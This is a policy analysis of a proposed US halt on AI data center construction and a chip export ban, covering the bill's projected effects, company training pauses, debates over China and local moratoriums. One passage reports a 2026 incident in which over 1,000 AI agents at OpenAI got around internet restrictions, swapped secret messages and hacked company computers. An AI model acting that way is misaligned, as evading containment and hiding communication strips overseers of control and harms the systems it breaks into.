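The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

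- Developers might have doubled their share without a halt too, since they have been gaining share for years. In that case the third row understates the effect, and the delay after one year would be nearly five months.
- Researchers need computers to test new algorithms, so a shortage could slow their work. If algorithms only doubled effective compute each year during the halt, developers who kept 25 units would be more than eight months behind after one year.
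- AI might speed up the search for better algorithms. If the yearly gain were fivefold with or without a halt, the same developers would be about five months behind.

Effective compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Ten times as much does not make a model ten times as capable, and developers sometimes find a new ability without a much larger training run. The example is more useful for comparing one kind of halt with another than for predicting a date.

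### The jump when building resumes

A pause in data center construction could make later AI progress more sudden. During the pause, researchers would keep finding better algorithms and chip designers would keep improving chips. When building resumed, developers could apply those improvements to a large amount of new hardware at once. People in the field call this an "overhang". They worry about it because testers and governments learn from each generation of models, and after a jump they would have less time to do so before the next generation arrived.

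If the halt in the example ended after two years and companies then took one year to add all the capacity it had blocked, hardware would grow about 11-fold in that year. Algorithms would improve threefold, so effective compute would rise about 33-fold, and developers would make about 18 months of ordinary progress in 12. To catch up with where they would have been without a halt, they would need to build even faster. If they did, the halt would have caused no lasting delay.

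Construction probably could not restart that quickly, because data centers and the power plants that supply them take years to build. Chip makers would cut production if their customers had nowhere to put the chips. Condition (C) would also require that communities be able to reject new projects. The overhang argument is therefore stronger against a short halt, after which crews could return to half-finished sites, than against a long one. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting how much capacity companies could add each year after the halt, but the bill has no such limit.

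The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a related objection in September, after Sanders called for a pause on AI development itself. Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" and argued that stopping could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). A delay of a few months does little good unless researchers use it to make AI safer.

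The bill partly addresses AI safety, because Congress would have to require government approval of AI products before construction could resume. But it doesn't fund safety research, and companies could use the halt to make their existing computers more productive.

### The companies' own pauses in 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay affects pretraining, the long first stage of training, and lasts at least six weeks.

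Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors. He proposed that Congress require every company at the frontier to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median results from the group's model, with wide uncertainty around them:

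| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

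The first figure is tiny because Anthropic stopped one activity and continued its other research. Its staff can improve their methods while they wait, so the delayed run should start with better ones. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. His figures for the longer wait generously assume that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in an AI model.

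OpenAI's pause of some training in August was also temporary. Neither company's pause limited the supply of computing power, so they are weak evidence of what a national construction halt that could last for years would do. But Lifland's estimates suggest that a rule on how developers use their models can slow AI substantially. A required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, which is within the range of delays that a one-year construction halt causes in the worked example. The comparison is rough because the two estimates measure different things. The wait would also leave construction workers in their jobs.

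Even so, Lifland would like a longer wait, and other critics were harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, as a proposal to drive at 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the figure to 85, and he still thinks the driver needs to stop.

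### Those who welcomed the bill

In a debate on the website of the magazine Asterisk, Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, shared many of Sanders's concerns but called the bill a "double-bank shot at AI safety". It would regulate buildings to limit computing power, which is in turn meant to hold back what AI can do. She argued that nuclear nonproliferation has worked fairly well because weapons programs need rare materials, while a data center needs mostly land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, only some of which are easy to control.

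A reader replied that Purser had not engaged with the strongest version of the proposal. The reader wrote that the bill, with its ban on exporting chips, was "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". In the replies on Asterisk, Purser accepted that description and agreed that the bill would slow AI at least slightly if it could pass. She objected to using up American influence over the chip supply on a bundle of labor and environmental demands.

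Another reader argued that the bill is useful even if it never becomes law, because people who come to it over their electricity bills or jobs also hear about the risk of losing control of AI. They may listen because the sponsors take their concerns seriously. The reader compared this with the campaign for more housing, which has brought together developers, young renters and socialists who otherwise dislike each other.

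Others valued the bill as a political signal. Ocasio-Cortez may run for president in 2028, and her support could push other Democratic candidates to take a position on AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Brad Carson of Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, described Sanders's approach as the fallback if Congress passes no federal rules. That prospect gives companies a reason to accept milder rules now.

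In April, Sanders held a panel at the Capitol with four researchers who share his fears about AI: Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 pause letter, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese experts. All four said that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction was not too high, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Tegmark put the risk of civilizational collapse from unregulated AI well above 20 percent. Their agreement about the danger does not establish that halting construction is the right response.

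The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, a newsletter from a research group that organizes public statements on AI risk, described the bill without taking a side. It noted that regulators would have to interpret several terms, for example by deciding which foreign laws count as "comparable" under the export ban.

### Those who would limit models or research instead

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than the United States could wait on its own. He also supports limits on how much computing power companies may use for AI research. In the worked example, the bill would let developers move computers into research, but such a limit would stop them.

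The AI Futures Project says the federal government could already require companies to slow frontier development with almost no preparation. In July, six authors from the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. They would slow research, make developers more open about their work, and spread power across more companies and countries. A construction halt would help slow research but could work against spreading power, because it would put new companies that own no data centers at a disadvantage.

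Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, have drafted an international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. Limiting research would reduce the overhang, because algorithms would improve more slowly while training was limited. The agreement would also keep today's safe uses of AI available. The bill takes almost the opposite approach, since it doesn't restrict training or research but could make computing power scarcer for everyone.

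The bill's limits would be easier to check than limits on training runs, however, because satellites can photograph a construction site but not a training run. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their agreement because the countries involved do not trust each other. Officials could start enforcing a halt on construction with existing tools, which is an advantage for people who doubt that governments can inspect training runs soon.

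The companies' leaders and staff have asked for something milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He still supports a slowdown, but not the kind of national halt that the sponsors propose.

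His alternative is a federal law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, let the government or licensed organizations test them, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees have. The law would also impose the waiting period and regulate the overall pace of frontier development. Lifland supports the first three parts, but he doubts that Amodei can make the risks "very small" without an agreement between countries.

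Earlier in the year, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. He strongly endorses the request and would go somewhat further. He takes the letter as evidence that many employees expect AI to speed up its own development soon and are frightened of the result.

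### The fear of making AI safety partisan

Purser also warned that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a "left" issue when it needs support from both parties. She noted that Sanders's February statement on the Denver moratorium had put electricity and the environment before the risks of AI. The reader who defended the bill replied that the March announcement opened with the safety of humanity. Both cite their texts correctly, but most of the bill's conditions have little to do with catastrophic risk, so a member of Congress who cared only about such risk would have to vote for many other policies too.

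Some people who fear extinction from AI consider the common arguments about data centers' water and energy use weak, and they worry that opponents will use those arguments to dismiss every proposal to regulate AI. Future limits on training could then look like disguised environmental policy. These people would most like a bill that gets Congress to discuss a pause without becoming law.

Supporters of local moratoriums have a similar worry. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* agrees with the sponsors about halting construction but warns that partisan language could break up the coalitions of conservatives and liberals that have fought data centers in many towns.

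So far there is little sign that the bill has driven Republicans away from AI safety. They have since worked with Democrats on the FRONTIER Act and on the Senate draft on blocking unsafe models, though talks on the draft stalled. Public concern also extends well beyond the left. In a Politico poll, about two-thirds of Americans said advanced AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

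### Sanders turns to the models themselves

Sanders has since asked for the more direct limits that many of these critics prefer, because of an incident at OpenAI that came to light in the summer. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) wrote that more than 1,000 AI agents had got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and hacked into another company's computers and then OpenAI's own. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and OpenAI discovered this only after the hacking.

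A construction halt would not have prevented this incident, because the agents ran on computers OpenAI already had. Better containment might have prevented it, and so might a rule against training such agents until the company could monitor them.

By early December Sanders was calling AI a "national emergency" and asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, are promoting a separate bill to do both, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The ban would be permanent, and the pause would last until federal safeguards were in place. Unlike the data center bill, this one would apply to developers who already have all the computers they need.

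## The hardware export ban and competition with China

The export ban in section 4 is the sponsors' main answer to the worry that China would keep building during an American pause. It would tighten the controls on China, but it would probably also cut off every American ally, and it would not stop China from making its own chips.

### What section 4 would ban

From the day it became law, the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit certain shipments of "computing infrastructure hardware". The bill defines this as semiconductors, integrated circuits and any product containing integrated circuits, including computers, networking equipment and data storage systems. The definition sets no minimum performance, so it covers ordinary memory chips as well as the newest GPUs. But the ban applies only to hardware meant for an AI data center or for training or deploying AI models "at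 scale".

The ban in Section 4 covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, as defined in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export sends hardware out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Singapore sells a server to a customer in Indonesia. An in-country transfer changes the user or use within one foreign country. If the ban covered only exports, a foreign buyer could import chips for a permitted use and then resell them to an AI developer in the same country or another foreign one.

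The Commerce Department would probably carry out the ban through its existing export regulations. Deliberately violating those regulations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the ban would carry penalties, which the construction halt lacks.

Section 4 uses the term "artificial intelligence data center", but the bill defines it only for section 3, in a definition that begins "In this section". Judges usually assume that a term has the same meaning throughout a statute, so they would probably apply that definition to section 4 too. This would make no difference for most sales, because section 4 also bans hardware for large-scale AI in general. But American companies could not supply a 25 MW liquid-cooled supercomputer in Germany that only forecasts the weather if the section 3 definition applied, whereas they could under the term's ordinary meaning. The sponsors could fix this by changing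 "In this section" to "In this Act".

The export ban in section 4 has no end date. The law that ended the construction moratorium would not automatically end the ban, because the clause on ending the moratorium covers only section 3. Companies could therefore resume building data centers in Ohio while the Commerce Department still stopped them from shipping servers to Ireland.

### Which countries could still buy

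The bill would still allow exports of American hardware to countries whose laws or regulations are "comparable" to the laws that would end the moratorium. The United States does not have those laws yet, so the Commerce Department would have to compare foreign laws with a list of goals. The bill does not specify how close a match has to be, or whether a country must meet all three conditions.

The European Union would be one of the closest to qualifying. Its AI Act regulates powerful general-purpose models and requires checks on some high-risk systems before companies sell them, which partly meets condition (A). But it does not share AI companies' wealth with the public or ban subsidies for data centers. On a strict reading, probably no country would qualify on the first day, so Britain, Japan and Canada would lose access to the hardware along with China.

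China already comes closer to meeting condition (A) than the United States does, because companies there must register public chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment. But it would fail condition (C), which forbids subsidies. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published by a group that promotes bitcoin, puts Chinese subsidies at up to half of data center operators' energy costs.

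The bill does not name anyone to judge whether foreign laws are "comparable," but the task would presumably fall to the Secretary of Commerce. A secretary who disliked the ban could interpret the word loosely and approve exports to most allies.

The first country to pass comparable laws could import American chips without adopting its own moratorium, and could build data centers while construction in the United States was paused. This would give other governments a strong reason to pass the laws the sponsors want, but it would do so by letting them build the data centers that Americans had given up.

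### The export rules in December 2026

Current export controls rely mainly on licenses and focus on China. Since November 2023, American companies have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. Commerce restated this requirement on May 31, 2026, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, writes in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* that data centers that had already received such chips without a license may keep using them for now.

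The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened these rules in 2026. In January, Commerce stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell China chips like NVIDIA's H200, which predates the GB200 generation, and began deciding case by case. Sellers must certify that American buyers have enough supply and must have the chips tested in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a vendor's blog post, also lists a 25 percent tariff and a 50 percent volume cap. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, had told a House committee that Trump's decision to allow these sales was not a routine commercial matter, MeriTalk reported.

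In November, Commerce restricted a common way around the controls. A Chinese company that could not buy a top NVIDIA chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Since November 19, a data center abroad has needed a license for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that Commerce also began requiring licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

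| | Current rules | Section 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Advanced AI chips and systems that contain them | Any chip or product containing one, if it is for large-scale AI or an AI data center |
| Countries | China, other countries of security concern, and five added in November | Every country without comparable laws |
| Can Commerce allow a sale? | Yes, with a license | No |
| American companies' own sites abroad | Exempt in the five added countries, if the exporter reports the shipment | No exemption |
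| Renting chips over the internet | Covered, if a data center abroad provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies | Not covered |

Section 4 would be stricter on China than current policy because it would end the H200 sales. Some of Sanders's harshest critics want something similar. Representative Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called in April for "ending Beijing's access to U.S. and allied technology". His joint statement, House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), credits chip controls with strengthening America's lead. Crawford wants to deny chips to an adversary, but the sponsors would also deny them to Britain on the same terms.

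### How long the American lead would last

Two Democratic senators have criticized the moratorium over China as bluntly as Republicans have. Mark Warner called it "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge, Fox News reported. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First". A pause would give China the lead only if China were close enough to catch up, able to expand without American chips, and ahead of whatever American companies could build abroad.

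The United States starts with far more computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that it had about 75 percent of the capacity in the AI supercomputers the group had identified, and China about 15 percent. The list covered only a fraction of the world's machines, so the five-to-one ratio is rough, and it may have changed since. If it still holds, the time China would need to catch up depends mostly on how fast China grows:

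| China's yearly growth in computing power | If American capacity is frozen | If American owners may swap in better chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times (the recent world rate) | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 times | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.5 times | 4 years | 15 years |

The last column assumes that better chips raise American capacity by 35 percent a year, the rate forecast in AI 2027. A one-year pause would leave the United States ahead in every case, but a pause of three years or more might not. A pause that long is quite possible, given the precedents for conditional moratoriums.

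However, the American lead in AI models is much smaller than the lead in computing power. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) cites an April Stanford University study in which the best American model scored only 2.7 percent higher than the best Chinese one. If China is only months behind, a one-year halt could end the American lead in models long before China had as many chips as the United States. In the last section's worked example, such a halt set American developers back by up to six months.

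American progress also helps China, which makes the effect harder to predict. Some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. If American models improved more slowly, those developers would have less to copy.

### China without American chips

China cannot yet make enough AI chips for itself. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Some private estimates were about four times as high. Companies worldwide added computing power equal to roughly 10 million H100s in 2025, judging by Epoch AI's figures for total computing power and its growth rate. Even 800,000 Huawei chips, each somewhat weaker than an H100, would provide less than 8 percent of that. Chinese output has probably grown since, but output elsewhere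 has grown too.

This shortage explains why Chinese companies try so hard to get NVIDIA chips. According to Rosen, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, drew attention in April to a $2.5 billion smuggling case. At around $300,000 for a server with eight GPUs, that sum would buy about 67,000 GPUs, a third of Kessler's figure for Huawei's whole year. The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to NVIDIA chips overseas.

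Section 4 is therefore a serious answer to the claim that China would fill the gap. Without American chips, China's growth would probably be closer to the bottom of the table than the top. But the Commerce Department can already refuse every export license for China, so current law could achieve most of this without a construction halt.

Section 4 would not restrict the machines China needs to make better chips, because they are used for manufacturing rather than AI. The bill would leave in place existing controls, which cover many of those machines. It provides no money to catch smugglers, although a worldwide ban would give the Commerce Department many more shipments to check.

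The worldwide ban could help Huawei over time. According to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argues that other countries will build on Chinese technology if the United States loses its lead. If France and Brazil could not buy from NVIDIA, they would have a strong reason to try Huawei. Chinese factories have few chips to spare now, so this risk would grow the longer the ban lasted.

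### Moving the data centers abroad

Critics also say that a halt would only move construction to other countries. The Daily Wire's *Why Silicon Valley’s Data Center Message Is All Wrong* warns that banning data centers would "push the capacity overseas, along with Americans' data". This would be a strong objection to a moratorium without the export ban, because models can be trained as well in Norway as in Ohio and American companies already operate data centers around the world.

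Section 4 answers this objection better than any other. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the ban would cover exports to American companies' foreign sites as well as to foreign customers. Microsoft could build a data center in Norway but could not ship GPUs to it until Norway had comparable laws.

Many of those chips, however, are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. The bill covers reexports between foreign countries, and Commerce already claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It is much less certain whether Taiwan and other allies would help enforce a rule that also cut off their own data centers.

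Owners of hardware already abroad could keep using it as before, though the ban on in-country transfers would make it hard to resell. Congress would also need months to pass the bill, which would give companies time to ship as many chips as they could to sites overseas. They would ship more the more seriously they took the bill.

Chinese companies could also keep using American chips over the internet, because section 4 controls shipments but not remote access. The November rule would still apply, but it allows licenses and a future administration could repeal it.

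These points make the China objection weak against a short pause and strong against a long one. The sponsors' best defense would be an agreement under which China paused too. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* says an American slowdown "would not be reciprocated". The recommendations for China's next five-year plan, which the Communist Party's leaders adopted in October 2025, support that prediction because they call for faster AI innovation. But nobody has tested whether China would agree to a pause if the United States offered one. That question was the subject of the panel Sanders held a month after announcing the bill.

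### The April 29 panel

The panel met at the US Capitol in the evening. Broadband Breakfast reported that its two Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined Max Tegmark and David Krueger online from China, where it was 7 a.m. on April 30. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, uses the Chinese date. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that most of the audience were congressional staffers and progressive activists.

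In Pekingnology's transcript, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Krueger put the risk of human extinction or something equally bad above 50 percent if governments did nothing. Zeng said nobody had a proven way to keep superintelligence safe, though he hoped people could eventually design an AI that cared about them.

Xue called the idea of an AI race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative". He said the real contest was a global one to build the best model that was also safe and reliable. He accepted that the governments were rivals, and proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese scientists could work together on safety standards and technical protocols.

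Tegmark gave the main argument for why rivals might cooperate. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, but each knew that a nuclear attack would be suicidal. A government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would have the same selfish reason not to build it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a nuclear first strike offered almost no benefit, while more powerful AI brings military and economic advantages up to the point where it becomes uncontrollable, and nobody knows where that point is. Krueger said Washington had never proposed to China that they stop together, so nobody could claim that it was impossible.

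Sanders introduced Xue as the chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng as one of its members, but he asked them nothing about censorship or surveillance. Xue described Chinese regulation as a balance between innovation and safety, and nobody challenged him.

### The attacks and Sanders's reply

Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said the real danger was letting another country set the global standard. Stoll reported that the investor Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning". Crawford called Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security" in a clip quoted by the blog Crooks and Liars (2026). The Washington Post's editorial board ran the headline "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous".

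Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, was more measured, telling Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. His worry is fair in Xue's case, since Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to China's State Council, or cabinet. A Chinese government that wants to catch up would benefit from an American slowdown, whatever Xue believes.

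Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. Competition "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation", he told reporters, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Within two weeks, the U.S. and Chinese governments were planning their own talks on AI risks. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he urged them to let top scientists share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior.

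Bessent's remark about global standards applies more to the panel than to the bill. Section 4 would be one way for the United States to set the standard, because it would use access to American chips to push other countries toward rules written in Washington.

### Claims of Chinese influence

On May 18 the Bitcoin Policy Institute published its report, which presents the panel as the "culmination" of a foreign influence campaign. Its author, Sam Lyman, is a former adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent, according to Domino Theory. WIRED's *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) quotes him calling the event "such an obvious psyop". House Republicans cited the report in a letter asking the FBI and the White House about foreign campaigns against data centers.

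One of the three main allegations in Lyman's report is that Chinese and Russian state media have run stories about American data centers and rising electricity bills. They have, but so have American newspapers, and bills did rise in the PJM grid region. Graham Webster of Stanford told WIRED that China's English-language outlets normally pick up stories from the US media.

The second concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who has reportedly given about $278 million to six US nonprofits. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that groups he funds promote Chinese government positions. This is the report's strongest evidence of a Chinese connection, but it does not show that those groups wrote or financed the Sanders bill. It also does not easily explain section 4, which would ban AI chip sales to China altogether, because Tricontinental, a think tank in Singham's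 network, has argued against American chip controls since 2021.

The third allegation is about European money. Lyman traces grants from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British billionaire Alan Parker's Oak Foundation to several of the more than 230 groups that signed the December 2025 letter asking for a moratorium. He does not show that the grants paid for work on data centers, and neither donor is Chinese. Lyman also finds it suspicious that Sanders introduced the bill 107 days after the letter, but advocacy groups write to Congress to get bills introduced, and three and a half months is not especially fast.

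The report also contains mistakes about Xue. It dates an interview in which he criticized US chip controls to February 2025, but places it "less than three months" before the panel, which took place more than 14 months after that date. According to the report, he repeated the criticism at the Capitol, but in the transcript nobody mentions export controls or the bill, and only Sanders mentions data centers.

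Better evidence of covert Chinese activity came in June, in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI could see the operators' ChatGPT prompts. They wrote in Chinese, posed as Americans, and asked for comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. Fake accounts then posted this material on X. OpenAI believes the operators worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of a standard scale for influence operations. OpenAI's finding that the campaign failed is more believable because OpenAI builds data centers and would benefit if people distrusted their opponents.

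In August, X reported 200,000 accounts linked to suspected Chinese influence operations. Only 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that X considered manipulative, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Graphika, a social media analysis company, had followed the subject on several platforms for a year and told WIRED that Americans were leading the online opposition.

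A few hundred accounts are a poor explanation for the opposition to data centers that pollsters have found. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points from February and March. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant in Silicon Valley, told Axios that anything that both Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, can agree on is "probably not a Chinese psyop".

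According to a WIRED investigation cited by Domino Theory, Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to technology executives, pays social media influencers to promote AI and raise fears about China.

Chinese operators may try again with more success. In 2022 they ran fake accounts posing as Texans to stir up opposition to rare earth processing plants, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has asked the Justice Department to investigate the data center campaigns. An investigation could show who paid for the fake accounts, but the merits of the arguments about electricity bills and jobs don't depend on who repeated them.

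## State and local moratoriums

While the Sanders bill has stayed in committee, hundreds of towns and counties have paused data center development. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause large data centers. Nearly all of these measures stop permits for a limited time, and none depends on Congress regulating AI. Officials adopt them because of noise, water, land use and electricity bills.

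### How a town pauses a data center

A developer usually needs a town or county to rezone the land, approve a site plan and issue building permits. Under a moratorium, local officials stop accepting or approving applications for these for a set time. *Moratorium Nation*, a dataset of local pauses, gives the usual length as 6 to 12 months. Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, accepts no rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center in the city.

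Officials are supposed to use a moratorium to write permanent rules. Many towns have no zoning rules for data centers, so without a pause they might have to judge a 300 MW campus under rules written for warehouses. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* explains that the new rules can limit where data centers go and how close they come to houses. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments that now adopt a pause before any developer has proposed a project. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials spend it collecting data, publishing information, and working with residents and the industry.

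Some local governments lack the power to impose moratoriums. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners twice declined to pause applications because of doubts about their legal authority, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026). Texas gives its counties very little control over zoning. St. Lawrence County, New York, passed a resolution in June urging its towns to consider moratoriums but did not adopt one itself.

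The developer of a proposed $3.6 billion data center is suing the village of Lordstown, Ohio, claiming that it adopted a ban and then a moratorium after the company had filed its plan under the existing rules. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*, which reports the lawsuit, adds that developers may treat even a temporary pause as a ban because they need to build quickly.

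### How many places have paused

A few communities in Washington State paused cryptocurrency mining in 2018, but moratoriums on data centers were rare until 2025. That August, St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first cities to stop their construction for a year, according to Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*.

Shortly before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March 2026, MultiState counted dozens of local pauses and 14 moratorium bills in 11 state legislatures. The bills had sponsors from both parties, but none had passed a chamber. In April, a tracker run by the firm Interconnected Capital listed 50 active local pauses and four permanent bans, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US*. Of these, 14 were new since March, which implies about 40 at the time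 of the announcement. Deseret News (2026) reported 69 active moratoriums from the same tracker, but that total probably includes proposals and expired pauses.

Later counts differ by a factor of more than ten:

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank | July | 54 local moratoriums |
| National League of Cities | August | At least 76 local governments had attempted a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully |
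| GatherGov, a company that tracks local meetings | September | 632 jurisdictions |
| Scripps News | October | Nearly 500 communities had passed a moratorium or ban |

The first figure comes from S&P Global and the second from Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), which warned that the true number was probably higher. No central register exists, so a count depends on how many towns someone checks. Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026) says that GatherGov searched agendas and minutes from more than 9,000 cities and other local governments, which should find small towns that never make the news. GatherGov also sells information about local meetings, which gives it a reason to publicize a high number. Still, Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported a total in the same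 range.

The total is therefore most likely several hundred, roughly ten times the number in March. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so even GatherGov's figure is less than 2 percent of them. But *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported that the pauses were concentrated in the Midwest and South. In California, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans between June and October, according to *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (CalMatters, 2026).

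### Projects blocked or delayed

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks data center projects that face local opposition. Its report *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents had blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That nearly equaled the total for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed 45 more, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. Those 45 were more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

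These totals can mislead because they combine canceled projects with delayed ones that may still open. The research firm Relae counts only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 in the third quarter, worth an estimated $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments denied seven of the 16, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. Most of the projects therefore failed without a moratorium or ban, since councils can vote to reject individual projects.

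### Maine's vetoed pause

Maine came close to adopting the first statewide moratorium. In April 2026 its legislature passed a bill, L.D. 307, that would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. A 13-member council would have studied where data centers should go and reported by February 2027. Maine had only nine data centers, so legislators were mostly acting before the industry arrived.

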